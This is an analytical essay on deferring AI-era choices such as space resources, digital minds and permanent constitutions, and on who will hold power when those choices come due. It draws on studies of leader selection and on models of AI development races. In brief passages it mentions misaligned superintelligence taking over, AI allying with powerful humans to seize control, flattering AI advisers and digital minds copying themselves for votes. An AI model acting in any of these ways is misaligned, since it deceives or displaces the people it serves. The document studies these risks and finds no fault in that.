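# Who Will Hold Power When Deferred AI Choices Come Due

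## Leaving AI choices to later decision-makers

Proposals for managing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often ask people alive now to prevent catastrophe and leave the hardest questions about what kind of future to build to later people, who will know more and have more time. Deferral means leaving a choice open now so that later decision-makers can make it. A deferred choice comes due when somebody makes it, on purpose or by default, and the holders of power are the people or organisations able to settle it at that time. Arguments for deferral usually picture them as informed, patient and fair-minded, but they may not be. Companies and states are competing hard over AI, and that competition may help determine who is in charge when the choices come due.

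### Choices still open

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, describe several choices of this kind in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI able to do research would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, raising, among other questions, that of who owns the resources of space. The Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so the first country or company to build large industries off the planet could outgrow all its rivals without using force. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still draws power from the land. Beyond the solar system, they estimate that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, and that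 sending a one-kilogram probe towards each at 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first arrivals could keep what they took.

Digital minds are AI systems that might have experiences or interests of their own. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and the firms that build them face conflicting incentives, because customers want companions that seem to have feelings, while an owner would prefer that the product deny having any. Simple rules for including such beings in politics can have bad results. For example, one vote for each running copy would give most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.

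A third choice is whether to make a constitution permanent. If one state became more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or if the major powers agreed on a common government, someone would have to write a constitution. Past constitutions have depended on officials and soldiers, who die, change sides or lose faith in the regime. AI systems could preserve a regime's values unchanged and enforce them. Two states could also bind their automated armies to a treaty that stayed in force after both regretted it. Either would be a lock-in, an event that greatly reduces the number of likely long-run outcomes.

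People can make these choices without a formal decision. Launching a fleet of probes, for example, settles the question of ownership. Something similar may already be happening with AI systems that make decisions on people's behalf. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that a handful of AI companies currently decide how much discretion such systems have and how they use it, and that even within the leading companies only a few people are mainly responsible.

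### What the case for waiting assumes about the decider

The best-known proposal for deferral comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) sets out a three-phase strategy for humanity. The first phase is to reach existential security, when the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster is low and stays low. The second is the long reflection, in which humanity works out what it wants before taking irreversible steps. The third is to act on the result. Ord hopes the reflection will yield a final answer about which future would be best. If reason can't settle some disputes, he would accept the best conciliation between the remaining views. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blog post on these passages, notes that he considers deals in which rival camps divide up the galaxies.

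Advocates of the long reflection differ over how long it should take. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the early statements. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)". The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years. MacAskill, who was using the phrase by 2018, spoke in one interview of 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years and in another of perhaps a million years. Ordinary life and progress would continue meanwhile. Ord says people need only be confident in the broad shape of their aim before each potentially irreversible step. He told Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, that he imagined a public conversation that people could join if they wished. Its subjects would include how to govern a growing number of planets, how far to let humans alter themselves, and whether diverging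 civilisations need a constitution to keep them from destroying one another.

Ord reaches his three phases by asking what humanity would do if it acted as a single, coordinated agent. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, challenged him on this, asking whether the long reflection would simply look like politics. Ord replied that it would have to meet a much higher standard. It should produce a consensus that people in a thousand years would still endorse, rather than a settlement that merely marked the point at which the parties, given their present strength, stopped fighting. He granted that public debate now falls far short of this. His hope rested partly on timing. Philosophers and authors can discuss the ideal future in some quiet today because nobody is yet able to bring it about, though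 he allowed that once people could, the question might be "fiercely fought over". That quiet discussion may well end before the deferred choices have to be made.

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes tyranny in which a small group oppresses everyone else and uses technology to make the arrangement permanent, so the first phase is supposed to have prevented it. It doesn't cover a long drift down a bad path that people could have reversed but never did. To avoid that, he relies on the reflection itself, and so on the quality of the people who conduct it.

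Lukas Gloor criticized this reliance in an article that MichaelA quotes at length. Some writers argue that preventing extinction keeps valuable options open even for people who fear that settling space would spread suffering, since wiser descendants could always decide against settlement. Gloor replies that a future controlled by careful, modest altruists would already have avoided most of the bad outcomes, so the option to stop is available mainly where it is least needed. He sees most of the danger in futures where things pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. Gloor still gives the option some value, because later people will know more about the world, but he thinks enthusiasts overrate it.

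The long reflection also needs somebody to prevent others from acting early. The economist Robin Hanson's central argument in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) is that holding back practically irreversible change for centuries would take coordination strong enough to count as world government. MichaelA, replying to a reader with a similar worry, wrote that only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes need stopping, and that a world that had reached existential security would probably have learnt something about how to stop them. In either case, the enforcer would hold power long before the reflection reached any conclusions.

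MacAskill has since proposed a more general idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). He defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which a society is on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at an ideal end-state, and protopianism, which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time. He says that utopias often look abhorrent to later generations, and that protopianism gives no way to rank many huge problems that arrive together. The long reflection is one form viatopia might take. Viatopia's ingredients include goods that would help a society whatever its aims, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge and a very low risk of catastrophe. They also include conditions for steering well: open options, people able and willing to reflect on their values, debate in which better arguments win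 over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the rest.

Viatopia therefore relies less on any single decision-maker than the long reflection does, and more on the surrounding institutions. It still needs people who will build those institutions and then tolerate them. MacAskill treats who decides as part of the design problem. According to a summary of his 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, viatopia's key questions include how widely to distribute power, whether humans, AIs or future generations should have it, and when to make major decisions. His model there is the United States Constitutional Convention, which he credits with locking in a process that leaves room for experiment.

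Another argument for waiting is that people could get help from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. On this view, if superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter. If it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its makers intend, people can ask it to solve whatever problems remain. People should therefore work on alignment and leave everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. They see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which will probably come late, or in searching by hand for drugs that AI may soon find much faster. They would even extend some delays deliberately, for example through an agreement that nobody sends settlement probes beyond the Solar System until society has had superintelligent help in thinking about it.

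MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the general case for leaving AI choices to later decision-makers because some challenges arrive, and some opportunities close, too early. People could use AI of middling ability to seize a country or a company, and they would then control superintelligence once it existed. The two expect this danger to come before a takeover by AI alone, since AI could take over more easily with powerful humans on its side. Among the opportunities, states are setting norms on autonomous weapons now, and the last significant agreement on outer space has stood for nearly sixty years. Treaties take years to negotiate. Political terms and chief executives' tenures also last for years, so whoever is in office when AI accelerates is likely to stay there through the critical period. Some bargains are also possible only before anyone knows who will win.

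Their remaining doubts are about who will have access to superintelligent advice and how they will use it. It might reach only company leaders, or a few people in one country. Procurement rules or data privacy concerns might keep it from politicians when they need it, and politicians who had it might ignore whatever they disliked. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials can already consult impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology. An AI adviser could also be built to flatter. The sceptic's argument therefore still depends on the imagined deliberators, who would put questions to the machine and act on its answers.

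Rapid change makes it harder to leave AI choices to later decision-makers. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Ord's deliberators, by contrast, have centuries. If the deferred choices must be made during a decade like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, people already in power or close to it will make them.

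### How the deciders could differ from those imagined

Holders of power could fall short of the imagined deliberators for three separate reasons. One is selection, in which some traits make people or countries more likely to gain or keep power, so that those who hold it differ on average from the pool they came from, even if nobody's character changes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a technology that speeds growth but is also dangerous. The countries most willing to cut corners on safety pull ahead, as do those with no concern for the environment or digital beings.

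Power may also change the person who has it. A founder who starts out no different from most people might sincerely intend to share the gains from AI, but after ten years of deference and flattery come to think that nobody else is fit to manage them.

A position may also change the incentives of an ordinary person whose character stays the same. The head of a laboratory who wants six more months of testing may release a system anyway because a rival is about to release one. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe conscientious actors lowering their standards in this way to keep up. Winning changes incentives again, because the victor no longer needs the cooperation it could once have gained by sharing power.

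Leaders may act ruthlessly because ruthless people are more likely to gain power, because holding power changes them, or because their position rewards ruthlessness, and each cause calls for a different remedy. Filling offices by lottery would remove selection but leave the effects of holding office and the incentives that come with it. Shorter terms would limit how long power can change a person. A treaty that rivals could verify might change the incentives enough for the same leaders to behave better. A survey that finds rulers more ruthless than their subjects cannot show whether ruthless people rose or ruling made them so. To tell these apart, researchers have to observe the same people before and after they gain power.

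### The argument in five premises

Together, these considerations form an argument that deferral is worth less than it would be if the imagined deliberators were going to decide. The argument does not by itself show that people who hold power today should decide now, because they also won contests to get it. That question is the subject of "Changing who will decide, and when to decide now". The argument needs all five of its premises.

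1. A deferred choice goes to whoever holds power at its due date. This would be false if treaties, founding documents or settled habits reliably delivered choices to the bodies for which people had reserved them. The historical record is in "What happened to past choices left for later".

2. Contests before the due date affect who holds power then. The contests may be between individuals, as in elections and promotions, or between organisations and states. Evidence on individuals is in "Which people seek power and win it", and evidence on organisations is in "Races between AI developers and between states".

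3. What wins those contests is not what makes a good decision-maker. The two surely overlap, since foresight and competence help with both, and the premise requires only that they come apart enough to matter. "Which people seek power and win it" covers personal traits. The wider question, about the values that spread when whole societies compete, is the subject of "Whether competition favours some values over others".

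4. The winners' power is narrow enough, or lasts long enough, for this to matter. One poor decision-maker among thousands does limited harm, and so does one who leaves office before doing anything irreversible. Whether AI would allow a few people to rule without much support from others, and for how long, is the question in "How AI changes whom a ruler depends on".

5. Advice, wealth and bargaining do not correct the difference. Superintelligent advisers might talk a mediocre ruler into good decisions. People might grow so rich that generosity cost them almost nothing, or groups that care about different things might trade until each had most of what it wanted. The case for and against these correctives is in "Whether the winners would decide well anyway".

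## Which people seek power and win it

Competition can put unusual people in charge only if something about them helps them compete. For individuals, the second and third premises therefore depend on how strongly traits such as honesty, intelligence or callousness correlate with getting power. Economists and psychologists have tried to measure this, and most of the correlations they report are small. A small correlation can still matter when many people compete for one position, and a short calculation gives the size of the effect.

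### What a contest does to the average winner

Suppose that n people compete for a position and the highest score wins, where the score combines everything that counts in that contest, including luck. Both the score and a trait such as ruthlessness can be measured in standard deviations (SD) from the mean. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one SD of the mean. Let r be the correlation between the trait and the score, which runs from −1 to 1. If the two are jointly normal, people who score s SD above the mean are on average r × s SD above the mean in ruthlessness. The highest of n scores is on average E(n) SD above the mean, so the winner's expected ruthlessness is r × E(n) SD above the mean.

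| Contestants (n) | E(n) | Shift if r = 0.1 | Shift if r = 0.2 | Shift if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 1.30 |

At r = 0.2 the trait accounts for only 4% of the variation in scores, and few people would notice the connection in daily life. Yet the winner among a thousand contestants is, on average, more ruthless than about three quarters of the pool. With a million contestants, E(n) is about 4.86, which raises the winner's expected ruthlessness only from 0.65 to 0.97 standard deviations above the mean.

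Repeated contests select for the trait more strongly than a single contest does. Someone who beats 99 rivals, and then beats nine other people who have done the same, ends up about 0.80 SD above the original pool on the trait, if luck in the two contests is independent. The winner of a single contest among the same thousand people ends up 0.65 SD above it. The difference arises because the trait helps in both contests, while luck in the first doesn't help in the second.

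The winners' average ruthlessness is a poor guide to how ruthless any one winner is. With r = 0.2 and a thousand contestants, winners vary in ruthlessness almost as much as the pool does, and about a quarter of them are less ruthless than the pool's average. The effect is larger at the extremes. The chance of being more than 2 SD above the pool's average is about 1 in 44 for a person picked at random and about 1 in 12 for the winner. For 3 SD, the chances are about 1 in 740 and 1 in 120.

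The same calculation favours wisdom if wisdom helps people win. If foresight correlates at 0.4 with the score and ruthlessness at 0.2, the winner among a thousand averages 1.30 SD above the pool in foresight and 0.65 SD above it in ruthlessness. Whether that person would decide better than an average one depends on the decision. Foresight might matter more in drafting a treaty, and ruthlessness more in deciding what to do with defeated rivals. A contest can also select against a trait, making r negative, as it would with bullying if colleagues refused to work for bullies. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence about particular traits in particular contests, which the formula can't supply.

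### Who puts themselves forward

The formula treats the pool of candidates as fixed, but people choose whether to compete. If honest people stay out, the pool is already less honest before any vote or promotion.

Two studies have used dice to measure whether dishonest people are drawn to government jobs. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2014) recruited 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the results, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody could tell whether a given student had lied about a given roll, but 34% reported a total that an honest person would reach about once in a hundred attempts. Students who reported higher totals were also more likely to prefer government jobs, by 4.2 percentage points per standard deviation. Students who gave less to charity in another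 game were also more likely to prefer them.

Hanna and Wang explain this by comparing private jobs with government jobs in India. Private employers pay abler people more. A government job offers a wage that hardly depends on performance, plus whatever satisfaction people take in public service and whatever they can gain through corruption. Government jobs should therefore appeal most to people who are devoted to public service or dishonest, especially among the able, who give up the highest private salaries to take them. Hanna and Wang worried that civil service exams, by selecting the ablest applicants, might also select the most corrupt. But they found that ability was unrelated to cheating, so a harder exam would not have changed how honest the civil service was.

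To check whether the dice game predicted corrupt behavior on the job, they also gave it to 165 government nurses, whose attendance Hanna and another co-author had checked with unannounced visits over about two years. Nurses who reported dice scores above the median were absent without leave about 7 percentage points more often than the rest. A nurse's score did not predict the attendance of the doctor at the same clinic, which suggests that the link came from the nurse and not from the workplace. Direct questions worked much less well, since the nurses' agreement with statements about bribery predicted neither their absences nor their dice scores.

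*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2018) reports a close variant run in Denmark, usually ranked the least corrupt country, with the opposite result. The 862 participants studied law, economics or political science at the University of Copenhagen, fields that supply most of Denmark's senior officials and about 40% of its members of parliament. In each of 40 rounds, students thought of a number from one to six, watched a die roll on the screen, and then reported what their guess had been, earning a small payment if it was correct. An honest student would be right about one time in six, so a student who claims 20 correct guesses is estimated to have misreported 40% of the wrong ones. This cheat rate averaged 36% among students who ranked public administration among their two favourite careers and 46% among the others. The gap is about a quarter of a standard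 deviation because students varied so widely. Roughly one in six barely cheated, and about one in five cheated almost every time.

In Denmark the generous students were both more honest and more drawn to public service, while those who cared most about pay were less honest and preferred the private sector. Controlling for these two motives reduced the link between honesty and career by 30%. Barfort and colleagues also asked the students to choose between a public and a private job at various wage gaps. The students' answers implied that higher public salaries would bring more dishonest applicants into government.

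Both results are consistent with dishonest people going where the rewards suit them, which was public office in India and finance and law firms in Denmark. If that is right, the positions from which people could settle deferred AI choices are likely to attract more dishonest people, because they will probably offer far more wealth and influence than a Danish ministry and so draw people who want those things. This is a long extrapolation, since the participants were students stating preferences about ordinary jobs, and neither study measured a wish to be in charge.

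For *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues brought 555 people to a laboratory at the University of Essex and asked each how much they wanted to be a manager, on a scale from 1 to 10. Managers and workers would earn the same on average. In 20 sessions the people who most wanted to manage became the managers, and in the other 19 a lottery chose them. Each manager then led four different teams of three through numerical, spatial and analytical problems, deciding who worked on what. A team's score was its lowest result on the three kinds of problem, so if a manager failed to notice that one was lagging, better results on the others did not raise the score.

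The people who wanted to be managers tended to be extraverted, comfortable with risk, and male. Their teams did about 0.13 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, but the estimate is noisy (p = 0.09). The gap falls to about 0.10 after adjusting for the skills and backgrounds of everyone involved, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Weidmann and colleagues write that people who want to be in charge perform worse. A more cautious reading is that volunteering did not indicate skill at the job, which is already a problem for institutions that fill their top positions with volunteers.

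Volunteers were also more overconfident. After the last round, the managers rated themselves against their peers. Compared with what they had added to their teams, the volunteers overrated themselves by 0.41 SD more than the others did. Among the volunteers, those who reported the best people skills did worst on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

Skill at allocating scarce resources and general reasoning ability both predicted good management among the managers chosen by lottery. In a simulation, selecting managers for their allocation skill produced managers 0.7 standard deviations better than letting people volunteer. Overconfidence is a poor starting trait for someone we imagine deliberating over deferred choices, though this experiment lasted about two hours and tested competence at a small task, not fairness.

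### Who wins

Some of the evidence on who wins power is encouraging for democracies. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked more than 200,000 people who ran for Swedish municipal councils or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010 to official records of their incomes, schooling and families. For men born between 1951 and 1980, they also had scores from the army's enlistment tests, which nearly every young man took at 18 or 19. One test measured reasoning, and psychologists then interviewed the recruits who did well enough on it and scored them for leadership. Recruits took the tests long before most of them could have held office, so holding office can't have affected the scores.

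Swedish politicians were more able than the general male population, although some economic models predict that politics attracts the less able because they give up less by leaving other work. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the male population in reasoning and 0.70 above it in leadership, and members of parliament scored 0.84 above it in reasoning. The advantage grew at each step, from unsuccessful candidates to councillors to mayors to members of parliament. Mayors scored about the same as the chief executives of firms with 25 to 250 employees, who earned considerably more.

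Privilege doesn't explain most of the pattern. Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their siblings, who had much the same upbringing, and between 70% and 78% of the gap remained, depending on the measure. The politicians also didn't come mainly from rich homes. Their fathers' earnings in 1979 were spread almost as evenly as everyone else's, while the fathers of doctors and of chief executives of large firms had earned much more than average.

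Parliament has 349 seats, about one for every 20,000 adults. If all Swedish adults had competed for them on a single score and the top 349 had won, the winners' scores would have averaged about 4.1 SD above the mean. By the formula, an advantage of 0.84 SD in reasoning would then imply a correlation of roughly 0.2 between reasoning ability and whatever gets a person into parliament. Most Swedes never run, so this correlation reflects the combined effect of entry, party nominations and votes. So a correlation of 0.2 with a trait most people would want their rulers to have can produce a parliament whose members are noticeably cleverer than the average adult.

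For premise 3, this is evidence that the qualities that help people win power overlap with those that help them decide well. The evidence is limited because the army's leadership score covers social maturity, energy, intensity and emotional stability, but not honesty or concern for others. Competition for office in Sweden is also mild, since parties rank their candidates before voters see them, most councillors have another job, and a campaign costs a candidate almost nothing.

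Research on the traits that people fear in leaders comes mainly from workplaces. Psychologists use "psychopathic traits" for a tendency to manipulate other people, emotional coldness and antisocial behaviour, which people can have to varying degrees without being clinical cases. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined earlier studies, 92 datasets according to Medical News Today, and found that these traits had a weak positive association with becoming a leader and a weak negative one with leading effectively. Psychologists commonly call a correlation of about 0.1 weak. At that value, the winner among a thousand contenders would, on average, score 0.32 standard deviations above the pool's mean on these traits.

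Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, concluded that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath. They also concluded that employers are failing to screen out men with psychopathic tendencies but penalise women who behave the same way. The correlation between a trait and winning power can therefore differ between men and women.

People with more psychopathic traits seem to be worse at their jobs. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis in which they performed their tasks worse, helped colleagues less and did more to harm their workplaces. Promotion based on measured results should therefore work against them. If they still become leaders slightly more often, whoever promotes them must be responding to something other than results.

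*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2014) found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but no more effective once they did, and that extraversion accounted for their advantage in becoming leaders. People who talk readily and confidently get noticed, and some of them are narcissists. Similarly, extraverts in the Essex experiment were keener to manage, but among the volunteers, the more extraverted managers did worse.

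*People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work* (Anderson, Sharps and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence against the idea that being disagreeable helps people gain power. Most research measures leaders' personalities after they have become leaders. This study instead compared personality tests that 671 people, in two groups, had taken as students with the power they reported having gained at work about 14 years later. In one group, co-workers also rated that power. Disagreeable people had gained no more power than anyone else, but extraverts had gained more.

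Their study of behaviour at work explains why. Disagreeable people intimidated others more often, which helped them gain power, but they were also less generous and considerate, which lost them allies. The two effects cancelled out. With r near zero, the formula gives a shift near zero, whether ten people compete or a million. But this result depends on the need for allies. If intimidation worked as well as before and generosity no longer earned any support, the two effects would stop cancelling out. The section "How AI changes whom a ruler depends on" discusses how AI might change that need.

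### What holding power does to people

Researchers can separate the effects of holding power from those of selection by assigning power at random or by finding cases where chance decided who got it.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues had volunteers play laboratory games for real money in which leaders divided payments between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose what was best for the group or take more for themselves, which shrank the total. The experimenters varied the number of followers and how much freedom leaders had to choose. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders made more corrupt decisions when they had more followers and when they had more freedom. In the second, with 240 participants, leaders made repeated decisions. Those who had scored as more honest behaved better at first, but their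 honesty did not protect them from getting worse as they continued to exercise power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone.

If the result about honesty holds outside the laboratory, choosing honest people would secure good behaviour only for a time. This matters for the argument for deferral because the long reflection would last for centuries. But leaders with more followers also had more people to take from, so the experiment changed the temptation along with the power. The worse behaviour may therefore reflect the incentives of the position more than a change in the person, and the same leader might have behaved well again after losing the position.

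The testosterone finding deserves less trust than the rest because it depends on a statistical interaction in a modest sample. Hormonal findings in related research have replicated poorly. A well-known experiment with 42 people found that holding an expansive posture raised testosterone, but a later replication with 200 people found no effect on hormones or risk-taking.

*Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians* (Enemark, Gibson and colleagues, 2016) compared Zambian politicians who had narrowly won elections with others who had narrowly lost. Narrow winners and losers should be much the same kind of people, so any later difference between them probably comes from holding office. The politicians played games for money that measured reciprocity, the habit of returning favours, and those who had held office returned favours more. Office therefore changed their behaviour, but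 whether it corrupted their character depends on what the favours are, because the reciprocity that legislators need to pass a budget also keeps bribery going.

Among the Indian nurses, those with longer careers in government reported higher dice totals. Years of public service may have taught them to cheat, or honest nurses may have left. Hanna and Wang tested each nurse only once, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

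### From offices and firms to dictators

Deferral is most dangerous where a few people could settle everything, and the writers who worry most about which people gain power have those cases in mind. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument about governments that try to direct a whole economy in "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). When such a government can't get agreement on a plan, Hayek argued, people turn to a leader with a large, disciplined following. To build one quickly, the leader recruits people who share simple views, since educated people tend to disagree with each other, and gullible people, who have few convictions of their own. He holds them together with hatred of an enemy, which unites people more easily than any positive aim. Once in power, he needs subordinates who will carry out cruel orders. Decent people refuse,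 so those who are willing can win promotion by obeying.

Hayek relied on reasoning and the examples of his time, and measured nothing. The dice studies modestly support his claim that the nature of a job decides who wants it. His last step also implies that r varies between societies. A regime that needs torturers will select for cruelty, unlike a Swedish municipality that needs somebody to run its schools, so the Swedish evidence is of little use for predicting what happens under such a regime.

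Althaus and Baumann (2020) brought the concern into the literature on the long-term future with *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*. They define malevolence as a cluster of traits psychologists call the dark tetrad: narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a cynical readiness to manipulate) and sadism. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and argue that such people are more likely than others to seek power and to use it terribly, so advanced technology could let them do unprecedented damage.

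MacAskill takes a similar view in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He writes that people likely to become global dictators are more likely than others to have dark-tetrad traits, so extreme outcomes, such as torturing enemies for entertainment, are more likely than if an average person became dictator. Even a dictator without these traits would escape the arguments and social pressure that usually push people to reconsider their values, making extensive reflection less likely. The support he lists for the claim about personality is thin, consisting of two articles on the psychology of dictators.

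There is better evidence on living autocrats, but not much. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used experts' ratings of 157 political leaders who had stood in elections around the world, including 14 autocrats. The experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and more narcissistic, manipulative and callous than the other leaders. The sample of autocrats is small, and the raters knew whom they were rating. An expert who has watched a president jail his opponents will probably call him callous, whatever he was like before. The ratings also date from after these people had gained power, so the gap could come from which people gain power, how ruling changes them, or what an autocrat has to do to survive.

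The claim about dictators could mean that dark traits are somewhat more common among people who win extreme power than among people in general, or that a typical winner is seriously malevolent. The weaker claim requires only a positive correlation (r) between dark traits and winning, which is compatible with the workplace evidence, where correlations range from zero to weakly positive. The stronger claim requires a much larger r. For the winner among a thousand contestants to average 2 SD above the pool in malevolence, r would have to be about 0.62, and even with a million contestants it would have to be about 0.41. No correlation for a dark trait in the workplace research comes near either figure. The stronger claim therefore requires that contests for extreme power reward malevolence several times more than contests for promotion do.

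Purges and coups reward a willingness to kill, which doesn't help a store manager get promoted, and each purge adds another contest to the formula. The workplace studies may also underestimate the correlation, r. Many of them rely on questionnaires, and skilled manipulators will probably give the answers that look best, as the failure of direct questions about bribery in India suggests. The formula also assumes normal distributions, which may break down at the extremes, where a correlation measured among ordinary employees may not hold.

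But a dictator needs patience and the ability to keep allies, and many people with strong psychopathic traits are too impulsive for either. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are also a biased sample of dictators, since writers choose them as examples because of what they did and leave out autocrats who ruled uneventfully and retired.

The people most likely to hold power over AI may also reach their positions through ordinary contests. Heads of government win elections or rise through parties, and heads of AI companies persuade investors, boards and employees. If a few of them then gain much more power through the competition over AI, without another selection among individuals, existing research at least loosely describes the pool they come from. It suggests they would be more intelligent and extraverted than average, overconfident, and perhaps slightly more callous. The effects of holding power would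 add to these traits, and laboratory evidence suggests those effects could be considerable.

A slight excess still matters if most of the damage comes from rare extreme cases. Suppose r is 0.1 for callousness and the contest has a million entrants. The chance that the winner is more than 3 SD above average is then about 1 in 170, against 1 in 740 for someone chosen at random. Nearly every winner would be unremarkable in callousness. But if such an extreme ruler would do a thousand times the harm of an ordinary one and could not be removed, that small difference in odds would account for most of the expected loss from letting contests choose. Most of the data, however, come from people whom someone else could dismiss.

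## Races between AI developers and between states

Organisations usually lose power by falling behind rivals, whereas individual leaders can be removed by voters or a board. The leaders of whichever companies and states are ahead when the deferred AI choices come due will probably make those choices, so premises 2 and 3 need evidence about organisations as well as people. Competition could put careless developers in front, or it could make all developers less careful without changing which ones lead.

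### A race between teams that want the same thing

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took. A larger µ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners. Going from complete safety to no precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which is a tenth of the capability range if µ is 10 and twice the range if µ is 0.5.

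A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others.

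In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same safety level s and each wins one race in n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But a disaster also becomes more likely by ε in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The gain, ε × s × e/µ, equals the loss, ε/n, when s = µ/(e × n). If this value is more than 1, teams take every precaution. With µ = 1 and two teams at maximum enmity, each chooses s = 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five such teams, 80% do. Two teams half as hostile would both choose complete safety.

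Teams that know their own capability choose more precautions the more capable they are, with s = c/(e × n − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs only to discourage the runner-up from trying to overtake, so its safety level is its lead divided by e, again up to 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
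|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These races become more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak cuts corners on safety to have any chance, and a leader that sees a close rival does the same to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add to the danger too, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field.

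The result that public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on the assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) assume instead that a small lead only raises the odds of winning. States that discover they are far apart in capability then compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are close to decisive.

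In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the most capable team always wins. When each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more precautions, so the winner is also the most careful. All the teams have the same preferences, so none can win by being naturally more reckless than the others. The model therefore explains how competition could make every developer less careful, but it does not support the idea that competition puts the more careless developers in charge.

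### Teams that differ in caution

Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could differ between teams but don't pursue it. Suppose one team gives up 0.2 of its score for safety and its rival gives up 0.6, perhaps because the first thinks AI less dangerous or minds losing more. If capability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the careless team wins 82% of races. If capability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, so that skill counts for more, it wins 68%. If half of all teams gave up 0.2 and half gave up 0.6, the correlation between carelessness and score would be 0.57 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, much higher than the correlations for dark personality traits in "Which people seek power and win it".

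But a careless winner often causes a disaster, which may leave nobody to settle the deferred choices. When capability ranges from 0 to 1, the careless team wins 82% of races and avoids disaster in a fifth of those, while the careful team wins 18% and avoids disaster in three fifths. The careless team is therefore in charge after 60% of the races that end well. When capability ranges from 0 to 2, that share falls to 41%, so a world that survived such a race would more often have the careful team in power.

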